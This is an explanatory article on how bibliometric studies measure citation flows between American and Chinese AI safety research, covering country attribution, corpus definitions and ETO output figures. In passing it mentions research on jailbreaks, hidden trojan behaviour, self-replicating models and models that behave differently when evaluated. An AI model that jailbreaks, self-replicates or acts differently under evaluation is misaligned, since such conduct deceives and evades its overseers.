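# Bibliometric Studies of Citation Flows Between American and Chinese AI Safety Research

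## What a citation-flow study measures

Bibliometrics is the study of research through counts of papers, citations and co-authorships. AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The United States publishes the most AI safety research, followed by China. To find out how far researchers in each country build on work from the other, bibliometricians start with the citation flow, which is the number of references that papers from one country make to papers from another. They count references from Chinese papers to American ones separately from references in the other direction, and the two numbers can differ widely.

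Citation numbers matter because openly published safety research is one of the few things that rival AI developers can share without first agreeing on anything. Anyone can read a paper on a public server, but most other exchanges need somebody's permission, and governments watch them. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing new disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese-developed models.

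In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li argues that research cooperation outlasted the freeze in official contacts because it needs no diplomatic agreement, government budget or political sponsor, whereas cooperation on climate shrank once Washington withdrew its support. Li's evidence is mostly meetings and joint documents, such as the twelve rounds of talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which convened delegations of nearly 40 experts and produced a glossary of AI terms. This evidence shows little about whether other researchers in the two countries read each other's work. Citing takes much less organising than a dialogue, since one person posts a paper and another uses it, and it leaves a public record that anyone can count.

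Citations capture only part of the influence between American and Chinese safety research. The podcast notes for Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, about a two-week trip in July 2026, describe a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to produce a daily report on American safety discussion. That kind of reading doesn't appear in reference lists. The same notes describe a Chinese talk on isolating hazardous capabilities inside a model, which the host thought was essentially the same idea as recent work by AE Studio and Anthropic, reached independently. He may be right, but the talk has no published paper behind it, so there are no references to check.

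### From a reference list to a table of countries

A research paper ends with a list of the earlier works its authors used or discussed. Each entry is a reference made by that paper and a citation received by the earlier work. A paper's reference list normally stops changing once the paper is published, but the paper can keep receiving citations for years, so a comparison between countries has to fix the years it covers. Citation-flow studies also use affiliations, the institutions that authors list under their names.

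*R²AI*, a paper released in September 2025, lists Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, as its last author. Its opening paragraph, as Cognitive Revolution points out, cites the "Guaranteed Safe AI" agenda, which David Dalrymple and many co-authors set out in a 2024 paper. A citation database stores this as a link between two papers. To count it as a link between two countries, a researcher has to decide which countries the papers belong to, and the 2024 paper has authors at institutions in Britain, Canada and the United States.

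A country-attribution rule determines how a citation-flow study counts papers with authors from several countries. Full counting credits the whole paper to every country on the author list, so a reference linking a Chinese paper to one with British, Canadian and American authors adds one count each to China–Britain, China–Canada and China–United States. Fractional counting splits a single count between the countries. Both methods usually assign countries by institution rather than citizenship, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American.

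Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, show the procedure on a large scale. From OpenAlex, an open database of more than 200 million publication records, they took the articles from 1990 to 2021 classified as artificial intelligence. They added papers on any subject, up to 2023, that cite those articles. They then located each paper by its authors' institutions and dropped those they could not locate, which left about 1.99 million AI papers and 1.24 million others that cite them. For each year, they drew a link from country *i* to country *j* if papers from *i* cited papers from *j*, with a weight equal to the number of such citations. These weights form a table of citations between countries, with a row for each citing country and a column for each cited country.

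Citation-flow studies miss some papers, and the omissions are uneven. The Emerging Technology Observatory, whose safety figures appear below, warns that some articles carry no information about their authors' countries, and it excludes articles published only in Chinese. Those articles probably cite a good deal of other Chinese work. If so, excluding them makes Chinese researchers look less inclined to cite each other than they are.

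### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China were the only countries in the world, and that in one year American safety papers cited other safety papers 1,000 times, while Chinese safety papers did so 400 times. These numbers are invented.

| Citing papers | References to American papers | References to Chinese papers | Total references made |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
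| Chinese | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Total citations received | 1,140 | 260 | 1,400 |

Reading along a row shows where one country's references go. Reading down a column shows where one country's citations come from. The 900 and the 160 are domestic: Americans citing Americans, and Chinese researchers citing each other. The 100 is the citation flow from American papers to Chinese ones, and the 240 is the flow from Chinese papers to American ones. (Ideas travel the opposite way, from the cited paper to the citing one, and this catches out nearly everyone the first time.)

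The same cell can look large or small depending on which total you divide it by. Those 100 references are 10% of everything American papers cite. This row share describes the habits of the people citing, and one could fairly report from it that American researchers pay little attention to Chinese work. The same references are 38% of all the citations that Chinese papers receive. This column share describes the audience of the people cited, and it would be just as fair to report that Chinese work has a big American readership. Whether 10% is *too* low depends on how much Chinese work there was to cite.

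Now look only at the bottom line. Chinese papers received 260 citations. That is the kind of number that rankings of national research usually print, and it is compatible with a very different table:

| Citing papers | References to American papers | References to Chinese papers | Total references made |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Chinese | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total citations received | 1,140 | 260 | 1,400 |

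Every total is the same as before, but American researchers now cite Chinese work one-fifth as often, and almost all citations of Chinese papers come from other Chinese papers. Counting the citations each country received would not distinguish the two cases, even if we also counted the references each country made.

If the American-to-Chinese cell is *x*, the totals force the other three cells to be 1,000 − *x*, 260 − *x* and 140 + *x*, and *x* can be anything from 0 to 260. Measuring any one inner cell would therefore determine the whole table. Real citation data have more unknowns, because British, German, Canadian and many other papers also cite and receive citations, and each extra country adds a row and a column of unknown cells.

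Citation totals for AI research hide where the citations come from. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) broke citations down by source country, which amounts to calculating column shares. Half or less of the citations to Chinese AI papers came from outside China, while more than half of those to American AI papers came from outside the United States. Each country was its own largest source of citations, though each also supplied a sizeable part of the other's.

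Adding the two cross-border cells together also hides the direction of the citations. Gallo and colleagues build a directed network, but their measure of "knowledge exchange" adds up the citations in both directions. In the first invented table that sum is 340, which could equally mean 170 references each way or 340 one way and none the other. The measure can therefore show whether two countries are drawing closer or drifting apart, but not which of them relies on the other.

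### Which cells researchers have filled in

Most of the evidence comes from four sources. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in Washington, studies how technologies such as AI affect national security. Its public data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts research papers by subject and country. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, tracks Chinese safety research and briefs people abroad about AI risk. The people it has briefed include OpenAI's technical staff, whom its delegation visited in October 2026, according to Maxwell. Academic network researchers map the links between countries, institutions or individual scientists. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), for example, analysed more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers.

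In *AI safety*, an early bibliometric analysis of the field, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) noted that the field had survey papers but lacked quantitative analysis. They found a marked rise in activity from 2015. Several groups have since counted safety papers, and one of these studies partly covers the bottom line of the table. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives each country's share of safety articles and its share of the most heavily cited ones. The second figure reflects citations from anywhere in the world, with no breakdown by who cited the articles.

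You can't fill the right-hand column from paper counts alone either, because it holds references. You would also need to know how long the reference lists are and how many of their entries cite other safety papers.

Nobody appears to have published the four inner cells for safety papers as of December 2026. The most likely place for such a table was the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's report on the state of AI safety in China, which the company's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced on July 14 along with an interactive companion website. The published accounts of it don't mention one. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites the report's monthly count of papers, its list of 28 key research groups and the Shanghai AI Lab's share of the output. Cognitive Revolution describes the website as an explorer for a database of Chinese safety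 papers and the groups behind them. An earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), also counted Chinese papers. Such a database could in principle provide the Chinese row of the table, because every paper comes with its reference list, but somebody would have to collect the American papers too to fill in the American row.

Citation flows within and between the United States and China can be measured for AI research in general. In *One Venue, Two Conferences*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022) built a citation graph for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, that covers citations within each country and between the two. Doing the same for safety research is technically feasible, because OpenAlex is free to use and the steps that Gallo and colleagues followed would work on any list of papers. A researcher would first need a list of safety papers, and people disagree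 about what belongs on it.

Until someone does this work, the figures in the inner cells of the safety table have to come from studies of AI as a whole, on the assumption that safety researchers cite roughly the way other AI researchers do. That assumption could easily be wrong. Cognitive Revolution describes recent Chinese safety papers as near one-to-one counterparts of Western ones, on topics such as self-replicating models and models that behave differently under evaluation. If that is typical, Chinese safety papers may cite American work more heavily than Chinese papers on, say, image recognition do, and the substituted figures would understate how often Chinese safety papers cite American ones. However, this description is one visitor's reading of a handful of papers, and it offers no comparable evidence about what American safety researchers cite.

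## What counts as an AI safety paper

China is close behind the United States in some parts of AI safety research and far behind in others, so a count of each country's safety papers depends heavily on which parts it includes. ETO points out that safety research has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading research repositories. Anyone studying it must first assemble a safety corpus, the set of papers that will count as AI safety research. CSET researchers did this by following citations, ETO trained software to recognise safety papers, and Concordia AI chose them by hand.

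### Clusters of papers that cite each other

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for clusters of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They started from CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers by the citations between them. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail in certain circumstances, for instance when somebody has tampered with the input. Interpretability researchers try to make sense of the millions of numbers inside a model. In reward learning, a system learns its goal, often from a person's behaviour or feedback, instead of receiving a fixed goal from its designers.

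Toner and Acharya first took search terms from three overviews of the field, including "adversarial example", "inverse reinforcement learning" and any word beginning "explainab". They left out "distributional shift", which DeepMind lists as a safety problem, because researchers all over machine learning use the phrase. Their search produced 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of the terms and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and removed the clusters on subjects like spelling correction and electronic health records, which left 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped any in which less than 40% of the papers looked relevant. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

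Identifying safety papers by research cluster takes much more work than searching for the word "safety", but keyword search works badly. CSET, in a follow-up to its report *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, found that papers using the words "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" were scattered widely across AI research, while those using "interpretability" or "privacy" sat in fewer clusters. Clusters also include papers that never use the search terms but belong to the same line of research as papers that do.

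China's position differed across the three subjects. In robustness, both countries' output grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, but American papers still clearly outnumbered Chinese ones. In interpretability, the European Union was a close second to the United States, and China was much further behind. Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law encouraged the European work, because it may give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In reward learning, China's output grew significantly between 2015 and 2019 and reached third place, behind the United States and the EU.

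The mix of subjects therefore affects the national totals. About 40% of the 15,197 papers are in the robustness clusters, 33% in interpretability and 27% in reward learning. If Chinese authors had written 30% of the robustness papers, 10% of the interpretability papers and 15% of the reward-learning papers (all three percentages are invented), China's share of the corpus would be 19%. Excluding robustness, on the grounds that most of it is about fooling image classifiers, would lower that share to 12%.

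The eight clusters leave out "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that turned philosophical worries about AI into problems for machine-learning researchers. It is in a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers, which also includes books on superintelligence and the singularity. Toner and Acharya describe this cluster in an appendix because it had no single technical subject. Relevance was also hard to judge. The brief gives two estimates of the share of relevant papers in one reward-learning cluster, 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix.

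This method has a more awkward problem for measuring citation flows, because the clusters are built from citations. A Chinese paper that cites the well-known English-language work tends to be grouped with it, while one that cites mostly Chinese work may be placed in another cluster and left out of the corpus. A count based on the remaining papers would then overestimate how often Chinese AI safety research cites foreign work.

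Toner and Acharya also searched informally with Chinese translations of their terms and found no further clusters. This suggested to them that Chinese safety researchers either publish in English or cite enough English-language work to end up in the same clusters. The result makes a large, separate Chinese safety literature unlikely, at least as of 2021, but it can't rule out papers scattered thinly across other clusters. The search would also be harder to repeat now. CSET's database at the time included China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large collection of Chinese journals, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to such sources, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the successor database.

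### A classifier trained on examples

ETO wanted its corpus to suit many users, so it wrote a definition of safety research that it calls "broad by design". The definition covers research focused on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values and intentions), bias, user training and systems that work alongside people. It usually excludes most privacy research, philosophical argument about what fairness means, and bibliometric studies of AI safety.

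ETO's rules also exclude research agendas. Read literally, they would exclude the "Guaranteed Safe AI" agenda, so any citation table built from the corpus would omit the reference to it in *R²AI*. The software may not follow the rule in that case.

To build the classifier, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each one as relevant to safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of them and agreed with the original label 75% of the time. For comparison, two people who each marked half the articles relevant at random would agree 50% of the time. The developers then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them based on particular words, phrases or dates, and used them to provisionally label a larger set of articles. Finally, they trained a statistical model on those labels.

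Judged by the staff, about 27 of every 100 articles the resulting model flagged weren't about safety (73.1% precision), and it missed about 20 of every 100 safety articles (79.8% recall). The two errors roughly cancel out in the total, so ETO's count of safety papers could be about right even though many individual papers are misclassified.

Precision is probably lower in everyday use than in the test. The hand-marked articles came partly from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety papers are common, but ETO estimates that only about 2% of AI research is about safety. At that rate, 10,000 AI papers would include 200 safety papers, and the model would find about 160 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 9,800 papers, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would add 98 false positives and precision would fall to 62%.

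The false positives probably inflate China's share of safety papers slightly, because they come from AI research in general, where ETO finds Chinese authors more prevalent than in safety research. They also make the measured citation flows less accurate, because a misclassified paper on image recognition mostly cites other papers on image recognition.

Language is the other big filter. ETO's Research Almanac, which publishes the safety figures, includes only articles with an English title or abstract, according to its *Documentation*. A Chinese-language article with an English abstract can therefore qualify if ETO has a record of it, but Chinese policies have made such records hard to get. ETO warns readers to interpret its figures for China especially carefully.

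The data can change even when the definition of a safety paper stays the same. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, reported that the American share of ETO's safety articles was 40%. The next edition reported 30%, although five of the six years were the same in both. One new year of research would have to be very unusual to cause that drop on its own. ETO also changes its records of where authors work, most recently in the revision described in its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, so shares from different editions aren't safe to compare.

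### Papers chosen by hand

Concordia AI's corpus is much smaller. For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, its staff collected papers and preprints released between April 2023 and May 2024, and included only research on frontier models. They defined these as highly capable general-purpose models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and narrower systems with dangerous capabilities, such as those for bioengineering. GPT-3 did not qualify. Concordia acknowledges that this rule excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, but chose it to get a clearly defined collection that it can be confident about.

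The staff sorted the papers into categories adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher:

- Alignment, which covers controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions beneficial.
- Robustness, which covers resistance to outside disturbance, including attacks.
- Systemic safety, which covers wider risks such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes.
- Monitoring, which Concordia splits into evaluations for hazardous capabilities, interpretability, and a remainder that includes hidden "trojan" behaviour.

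Concordia also required a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors, whereas ETO counts a paper as Chinese if even one author is at a Chinese institution. Concordia didn't decide what counts as Chinese simply by where people work. Its 11 key research groups include ByteDance's responsible AI team, whose relevant research came from staff in the United States, and Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. Someone else could reasonably have counted both as American.

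Counts of groups are just as sensitive to the rules. Concordia listed 13 key groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, even though the number of papers per month rose from about 6 to nearly 15. The list got shorter because Concordia had tightened its criteria, so that a group now needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors (usually the senior ones) on at least three frontier safety papers.

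The frontier rule also affects which subjects look weak. Interpretability made up a much smaller share of Concordia's papers than other subjects did. *The State of AI Safety in China* attributes this partly to Concordia's rules excluding smaller models, which much interpretability research uses. The low share seems to confirm what Toner and Acharya found by a completely different method, but an American corpus selected in the same way might well look short of interpretability too. Concordia didn't collect one, so its figures can't be used to tell whether China is unusual.

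The meaning of "frontier" has changed since then. EconoTimes still uses the word for the 57 Chinese safety papers that Concordia counted in April 2026, so the 2026 edition seems to keep some version of the restriction. If Concordia kept the old threshold of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nearly any new paper on language models would now qualify, and part of the growth since 2024 would come from researchers switching to newer models. Raising the threshold each year would have the opposite effect.

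### One word for safety and security

The Chinese name for the field, 人工智能安全, makes the boundary harder to draw because 安全 (*ānquán*) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking researchers usually separate the two. *The State of AI Safety in China* defines AI safety as protecting people from harm that AI systems could cause through accidents or misuse, and AI security as protecting the systems themselves from attack. Concordia leaves out the security of model weights, data and buildings, but keeps topics that belong to both fields, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and models' resistance to adversarial attack.

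Translators have to decide how to render 安全 each time it comes up. Where the meaning is unclear, Concordia writes "safety/security", and Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI does the same in translating the title of a 2025 report from CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, picks one word or the other when it lists a Chinese standards committee's priorities for 2026: "AI application security classification and grading", "agent safety", and "AI safety guardrails". The Chinese text probably uses 安全 in all three.

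Chinese institutions often treat AI safety and AI security as one task. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project to address both data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. An American bibliometrician would probably classify the leaks as a security problem and the hallucinations as a safety or reliability problem.

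A keyword search for the Chinese term for AI safety returns papers on data protection and content control as well as alignment, while an English search for "AI safety" misses work by Chinese researchers who translate their field as "AI security". For example, Concordia added Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AI Security Lab to its list of key safety groups in 2024.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, show how easily this can happen in a careful study. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers containing a word that began with "safe", "robust" or "align". They didn't search for "secur", so a Chinese paper on securing language models would have been included only if it also used one of the other words. American papers can be missed in the same way, but American authors have separate words for safety and security and usually distinguish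 between them, so the omission probably excludes more Chinese papers.

### Four hard cases

The table applies each set of rules, read literally, to four kinds of paper. Real software or a real reader could easily decide differently.

| Kind of paper | Citation clusters (CSET) | Classifier (ETO) | Selection by hand (Concordia, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images that fool a small image classifier | In | In | Out |
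| Benchmark for a chatbot's handling of forbidden content | Probably out | In | Depends on the risks it tests |
| Jailbreak of a large language model | Depends on what it cites | In | In |
| Interpretability results on an American laboratory's website | Out | Out, though the subject qualifies | Out |

The largest cluster in the CSET corpus contains 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail. One example is a stop sign with stickers that a model reads as a speed limit. Concordia would reject most of these papers because the models are too small. It did accept a similar study by Tsinghua University and the company RealAI of image attacks on Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, which are frontier models. In the older literature, Chinese researchers came closest to American ones in robustness research, and excluding small models removes much of that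 work.

"Content moderation" can mean filtering what people post or controlling what an AI system says. ETO ordinarily excludes a benchmark for software that removes abusive posts from a social network, because it applies AI to a problem that already existed. A benchmark that checks whether a chatbot itself produces abuse counts, because it concerns the AI system's own behaviour. Tests for politically forbidden answers are harder to classify. Many Americans would call them censorship, but ETO's definition goes by what the people deploying a system intend, within what a reasonable outsider would accept. Whether such a test counts therefore depends on who the reasonable outsider is.

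Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* includes FLAMES, a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark that tests for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. But the report also welcomes a shift in Chinese evaluations towards dangers like power-seeking and chemical misuse, "rather than just toxicity, bias, and content security". It is therefore unclear whether Concordia would count a benchmark that covers only those older concerns as safety research.

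Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. They fit ETO's definition, which covers malicious inputs, and Concordia classifies them under robustness. One of Concordia's examples is a Tsinghua attack that uses a team of simulated chat agents to test multi-agent AI systems. The CSET search terms don't include jailbreaking, and Toner and Acharya fixed their clusters before August 2021, well before ChatGPT's release. A new jailbreak paper would join the robustness clusters only if it cited enough of the older work on adversarial examples.

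The corpora leave out the laboratory's interpretability post, although everyone would agree that it is safety research. The databases behind the first two corpora hold only journal articles, conference papers and preprints, and Concordia collects only Chinese work.

### Research that no index holds

Posts like that are a regular part of the field. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that a considerable amount of interesting safety work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, rather than in peer-reviewed outlets. By then, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review doesn't cover the discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where much of the alignment debate takes place. They added some influential preprints by following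 references from 11 well-known papers, but say that this wasn't comprehensive.

ETO records a citation only when it can match both the citing and the cited work to articles in its database, so it omits a Chinese paper's citation of a post on an American company's website. It also omits the post's own references. If unindexed safety research is mostly American, which seems likely given where the companies and forums that publish it are based, then Chinese papers cite American work more often than any database will show.

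The missing Chinese-language articles, by contrast, probably shrink the domestic Chinese cell. ETO also warns that its data for the latest two years may be significantly incomplete, and 28% of the distinct organisations in its database have no country attached. Better search terms won't fix these gaps, and the resulting errors can't be expected to cancel out because they affect different cells in different directions.

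### Narrow or broad

People who care mainly about alignment have good reason to prefer a narrow corpus. They want to know whether Chinese researchers who study how to control powerful AI systems build on American work on the same problem, and a broad corpus consists mostly of papers on other topics. The largest group of papers in the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh deals with noise and outliers in data. In the CSET reward-learning clusters, the most-cited work is a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations, and Toner and Acharya concede that much of the research in those clusters seems to be about making robots more responsive to individual users. If robotics researchers cite across borders at a different rate than alignment researchers, the average for a broad corpus is a poor measure of citation in alignment research.

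The obvious objection is that the sample is small, since Concordia's monthly averages imply only about 130 papers over thirteen months across all its categories. One long survey can contain more references than a dozen ordinary papers, so a single survey could skew a citation table built from so few. Splitting the table by subject or year would also leave very little to count in each part.

A small corpus also depends heavily on who selects the papers. ETO's annotators had a written definition that they had refined over several rounds, and they still disagreed on a quarter of the articles. Concordia's staff had to judge whether a paper was about safety, whether a model was at the frontier, and whether the Chinese contribution was substantial. But they published the full list, so critics can check every paper, which they can't do with ETO's private database.

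## How much safety research each country publishes and how often it is cited

The Emerging Technology Observatory counted about seven AI safety papers from American institutions for every four from Chinese institutions published between 2019 and 2024. The Chinese papers received fewer citations on average, but almost the same proportion of each country's papers were top-cited. The reliability of these comparisons depends partly on which papers count as American or Chinese.

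### Which country gets the paper

ETO uses full counting, so a paper with one author in Texas and one in Tokyo adds one to the American total and one to the Japanese total. A second author in Texas would not change either total. Adding the American and Chinese totals would therefore count every joint paper twice.

A paper's country depends on its authors' affiliations rather than their nationalities, so one person's papers can count for different countries. If a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford takes a job at Tsinghua, her new papers count for China and her old ones still count for the United States. If she lists both universities on a paper during the move, it counts for both countries, even if she wrote it alone.

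Companies are harder to place because they have offices in several countries. ETO's software matches the affiliation on the paper to an organisation. If that organisation has an entry in the Research Organization Registry, an open list of institutions, ETO takes the country from the entry. So a paper listing the affiliation "Microsoft Research Asia, Beijing" counts for China if the software finds a Chinese entry for the laboratory, and for the United States if it matches the affiliation only to "Microsoft". ETO warns that the software misses some name variants, and ETO doesn't link branches to their parent companies.

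Co-authors' affiliations often establish only one of the countries a paper counts for. One Microsoft Research Asia preprint in *The State of AI Safety in China*, on the misuse of AI in chemistry, has co-authors at the University of Science and Technology of China. It therefore counts for China whichever country the software assigns to Microsoft, but it may or may not also count for the United States.

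The papers by ByteDance's American staff pose the opposite problem. In ETO's data, a paper written only by that team could count as Chinese even though nobody in China worked on it. It would count as American only if the software recognised an American branch of ByteDance. Concordia left the team off its chart of the key groups' locations in China.

Concordia and ETO may also count Hong Kong papers differently. Concordia's report includes interpretability research led by Ma Yi, a professor at the University of Hong Kong. According to ETO's documentation, special administrative regions "may or may not appear" separately from the country they belong to. If Hong Kong does appear separately, ETO's total for China leaves out papers that Concordia would count as Chinese.

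Some people prefer to credit only the institution that led the work. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes a viral chart of papers at a large AI conference. The chart gave every institution on a paper one full count, but its compiler, Lopushanskyy, also made a ranking that counted only the first author's institution. Tsinghua came top of both, with 174 papers in the first-author ranking, so its lead didn't depend on minor contributions to other people's papers.

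*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a survey on the LessWrong website, assigns each safety paper to the organisation that presumably led it, so one Google DeepMind author among university researchers doesn't make it a DeepMind paper. But the survey also credits fellowship programmes, even those named only in the acknowledgments, which puts MATS, a programme based in Berkeley, California, at the top of its list with 48 papers. If a student at Tsinghua wrote a paper during a MATS fellowship and gave only the Tsinghua address, ETO would count it for China, while a country table built on the survey's rule would probably count it for the United States.

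The rule for counting joint papers matters most for the country with fewer papers. If American and Chinese researchers had written 1,500 of these papers together (an invented number), excluding them would leave 10,329 American papers and 5,272 Chinese ones. The ratio of American to Chinese papers would rise from 1.75 to almost 2.

### Output and citations since 2019

The latest figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory cover papers published from 2019 to 2024:

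| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Growth in output, 2019 to 2024 | 66% | 365% |
| Share of all safety papers | 21% | 12% |
| Citations per paper | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Top-cited papers | 1,643 | 916 |
| Citations per top-cited paper | 235.3 | 171.8 |

Germany is a distant third with 2,588 papers, followed by Britain with 2,471. Among organisations, Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among the ten companies that publish the most safety papers, and their papers average 63 to 78 citations each, more than those of Amazon or IBM.

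The American lead is unusual for AI research. According to the South China Morning Post, Stanford's AI Index Report found in April 2026 that China had passed the United States in both AI papers and citations. The two countries are nearly level in research on autonomy, which covers self-driving vehicles and similar systems. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), attributes 19% of these papers to China and 18% to the United States. These figures cover the same years and use the same attribution rule as the safety figures, so the way ETO assigns papers to countries does not fully explain China's smaller share of safety papers.

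Top-cited papers are the most cited tenth of each year's output. They make up nearly the same share of American and Chinese papers, at 13.9% and 13.5%. Both shares are above the 10% expected of a country whose papers did exactly as well as the whole field. The share is 12.7% for Britain, 10.2% for Germany, 4.3% for India and 19.4% for Australia, which also has the highest average number of citations among the ten largest producers.

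The average American paper has 35% more citations than the average Chinese one, even though the two countries get the same share of their papers into the most-cited tenth. These measures can differ because the top-cited rate treats a paper far above the threshold the same as one just over it, while the average counts every citation.

The top-cited papers account for about three-quarters of the overall gap of 12.6 citations per paper. Multiplying the number of papers by their average citations gives the American papers about 569,000 citations, of which the top-cited ones hold about 387,000. The Chinese papers have about 240,000, of which the top-cited ones hold about 157,000. Outside the top-cited group, the averages are much closer, at 17.9 citations for an American paper and 14.2 for a Chinese one.

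The same pattern appears among individual organisations. Tsinghua has 145 top-cited papers, more than any other organisation in the world, and they average 163 citations each. Carnegie Mellon has 126, averaging 366, and Google has 119, averaging 540. Google's papers make up 7% of the American top-cited group but received about 17% of its citations. Without them, the American average would fall from 235 to about 212, still well above China's 172, so Google's papers explain only part of the difference.

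Chinese papers are also newer on the whole, so they have had less time to collect citations. If each country's annual output grew at a steady rate, American output rose from about 1,500 papers in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and Chinese output rose from about 460 to 2,100. In that case, 55% of the Chinese papers came out in 2023 or 2024, compared with 40% of the American ones.

That alone can produce a sizeable gap. For example, a safety paper from either country might have 80 citations if it came out in 2019 and 14 fewer for each later year, down to 10 for 2024. With the steady growth just described, the American average would be 41 and the Chinese average 33, even though the two countries' papers did equally well in every year. These citation counts are made up, and the real effect could be larger or smaller. The top-cited rate avoids the problem because it compares each paper only with others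 from the same year.

The top-cited rate is therefore the better measure of how often each country produces influential papers. The average better reflects where the most heavily cited papers came from, but a comparison of the two countries' averages should first correct for the papers' age.

However, the near-tie depends partly on joint papers. A top-cited joint paper counts for both countries, and joint papers make up a larger share of China's smaller output. If 300 of the 1,500 hypothetical joint papers were top-cited, excluding all joint papers would leave top-cited rates of 13.0% for the United States and 11.7% for China.

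On the other hand, ETO covers Chinese journals poorly and misses citations from them to other Chinese work, so China's average citation count and top-cited rate could both be somewhat too low.

### Three editions that don't add up to a trend

The American share of the world's AI safety research fell between ETO's first and second editions, and again in the third. Together, the editions seem to show the American share falling sharply while China's stays flat. The first two rows come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*, and the third comes from the latest tables.

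| Years covered | All safety papers | American share | Chinese share | American papers | Chinese papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | about 12,000 | about 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | about 13,500 | about 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 11,829 | 6,772 |

For the first two editions, the paper counts in the last two columns are the total multiplied by the share. For the third, the counts come from ETO's country table. Since 11,829 papers are 21% of the field, the total is about 56,000.

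The American counts can't accurately show how output changed over time. Between the second and third editions, the American count fell by nearly 1,700 papers while the field grew by about 11,000. Both editions cover 2019 to 2023, and the only difference is that the third replaces 2018 with 2024. If the data were consistent, American researchers would have to have published about 1,700 more safety papers in 2018 than in 2024. Under steady growth they published about 2,500 in 2024, so the 2018 figure would have to be about 4,200, followed by a drop to 1,500 in 2019 that nobody has reported.

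The change was in ETO's data. ETO rebuilt its records of authors' affiliations, adding more than 3.5 million links between papers and countries and correcting others, and warned that some publication counts had fallen as a result. It also changed how it sorts papers into research fields and removed everything supplied by Web of Science, a commercial database, losing about 7% of its publications. ETO checked that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields. Even with no replacements, a 7% loss would take fewer than 1,000 papers off the earlier American count, too few to explain the fall.

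The correction of affiliations is the likelier cause. Google was the world's largest producer of safety papers in the second edition and is seventh in the third, though it hasn't stopped publishing. A new matching system is especially likely to change the count for a company with many offices and many ways of writing its name.

The revision seems to have removed mostly American papers, or American labels from papers that remain in the database. Extending the steady growth rates from the latest edition back to 2017 gives about 9,700 American papers for the years of the first edition and 10,700 for those of the second, compared with 12,000 and 13,500 in the original editions. The same calculation for China gives about 3,700 and 5,000, close to the original 3,600 and 5,400. This estimate is rough because growth was surely not so steady.

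Missing affiliations also make all the percentages too low. According to the Almanac's documentation, ETO includes papers without this information in the total for the field but may leave them out of the country figures. The ten largest producers have 31,796 papers between them, even counting joint papers more than once, which leaves at least 24,000 of the 56,000. Filling that gap would take another 26 countries with as many papers as Japan, which is tenth with 931, so a large part of it is probably papers with no recorded country.

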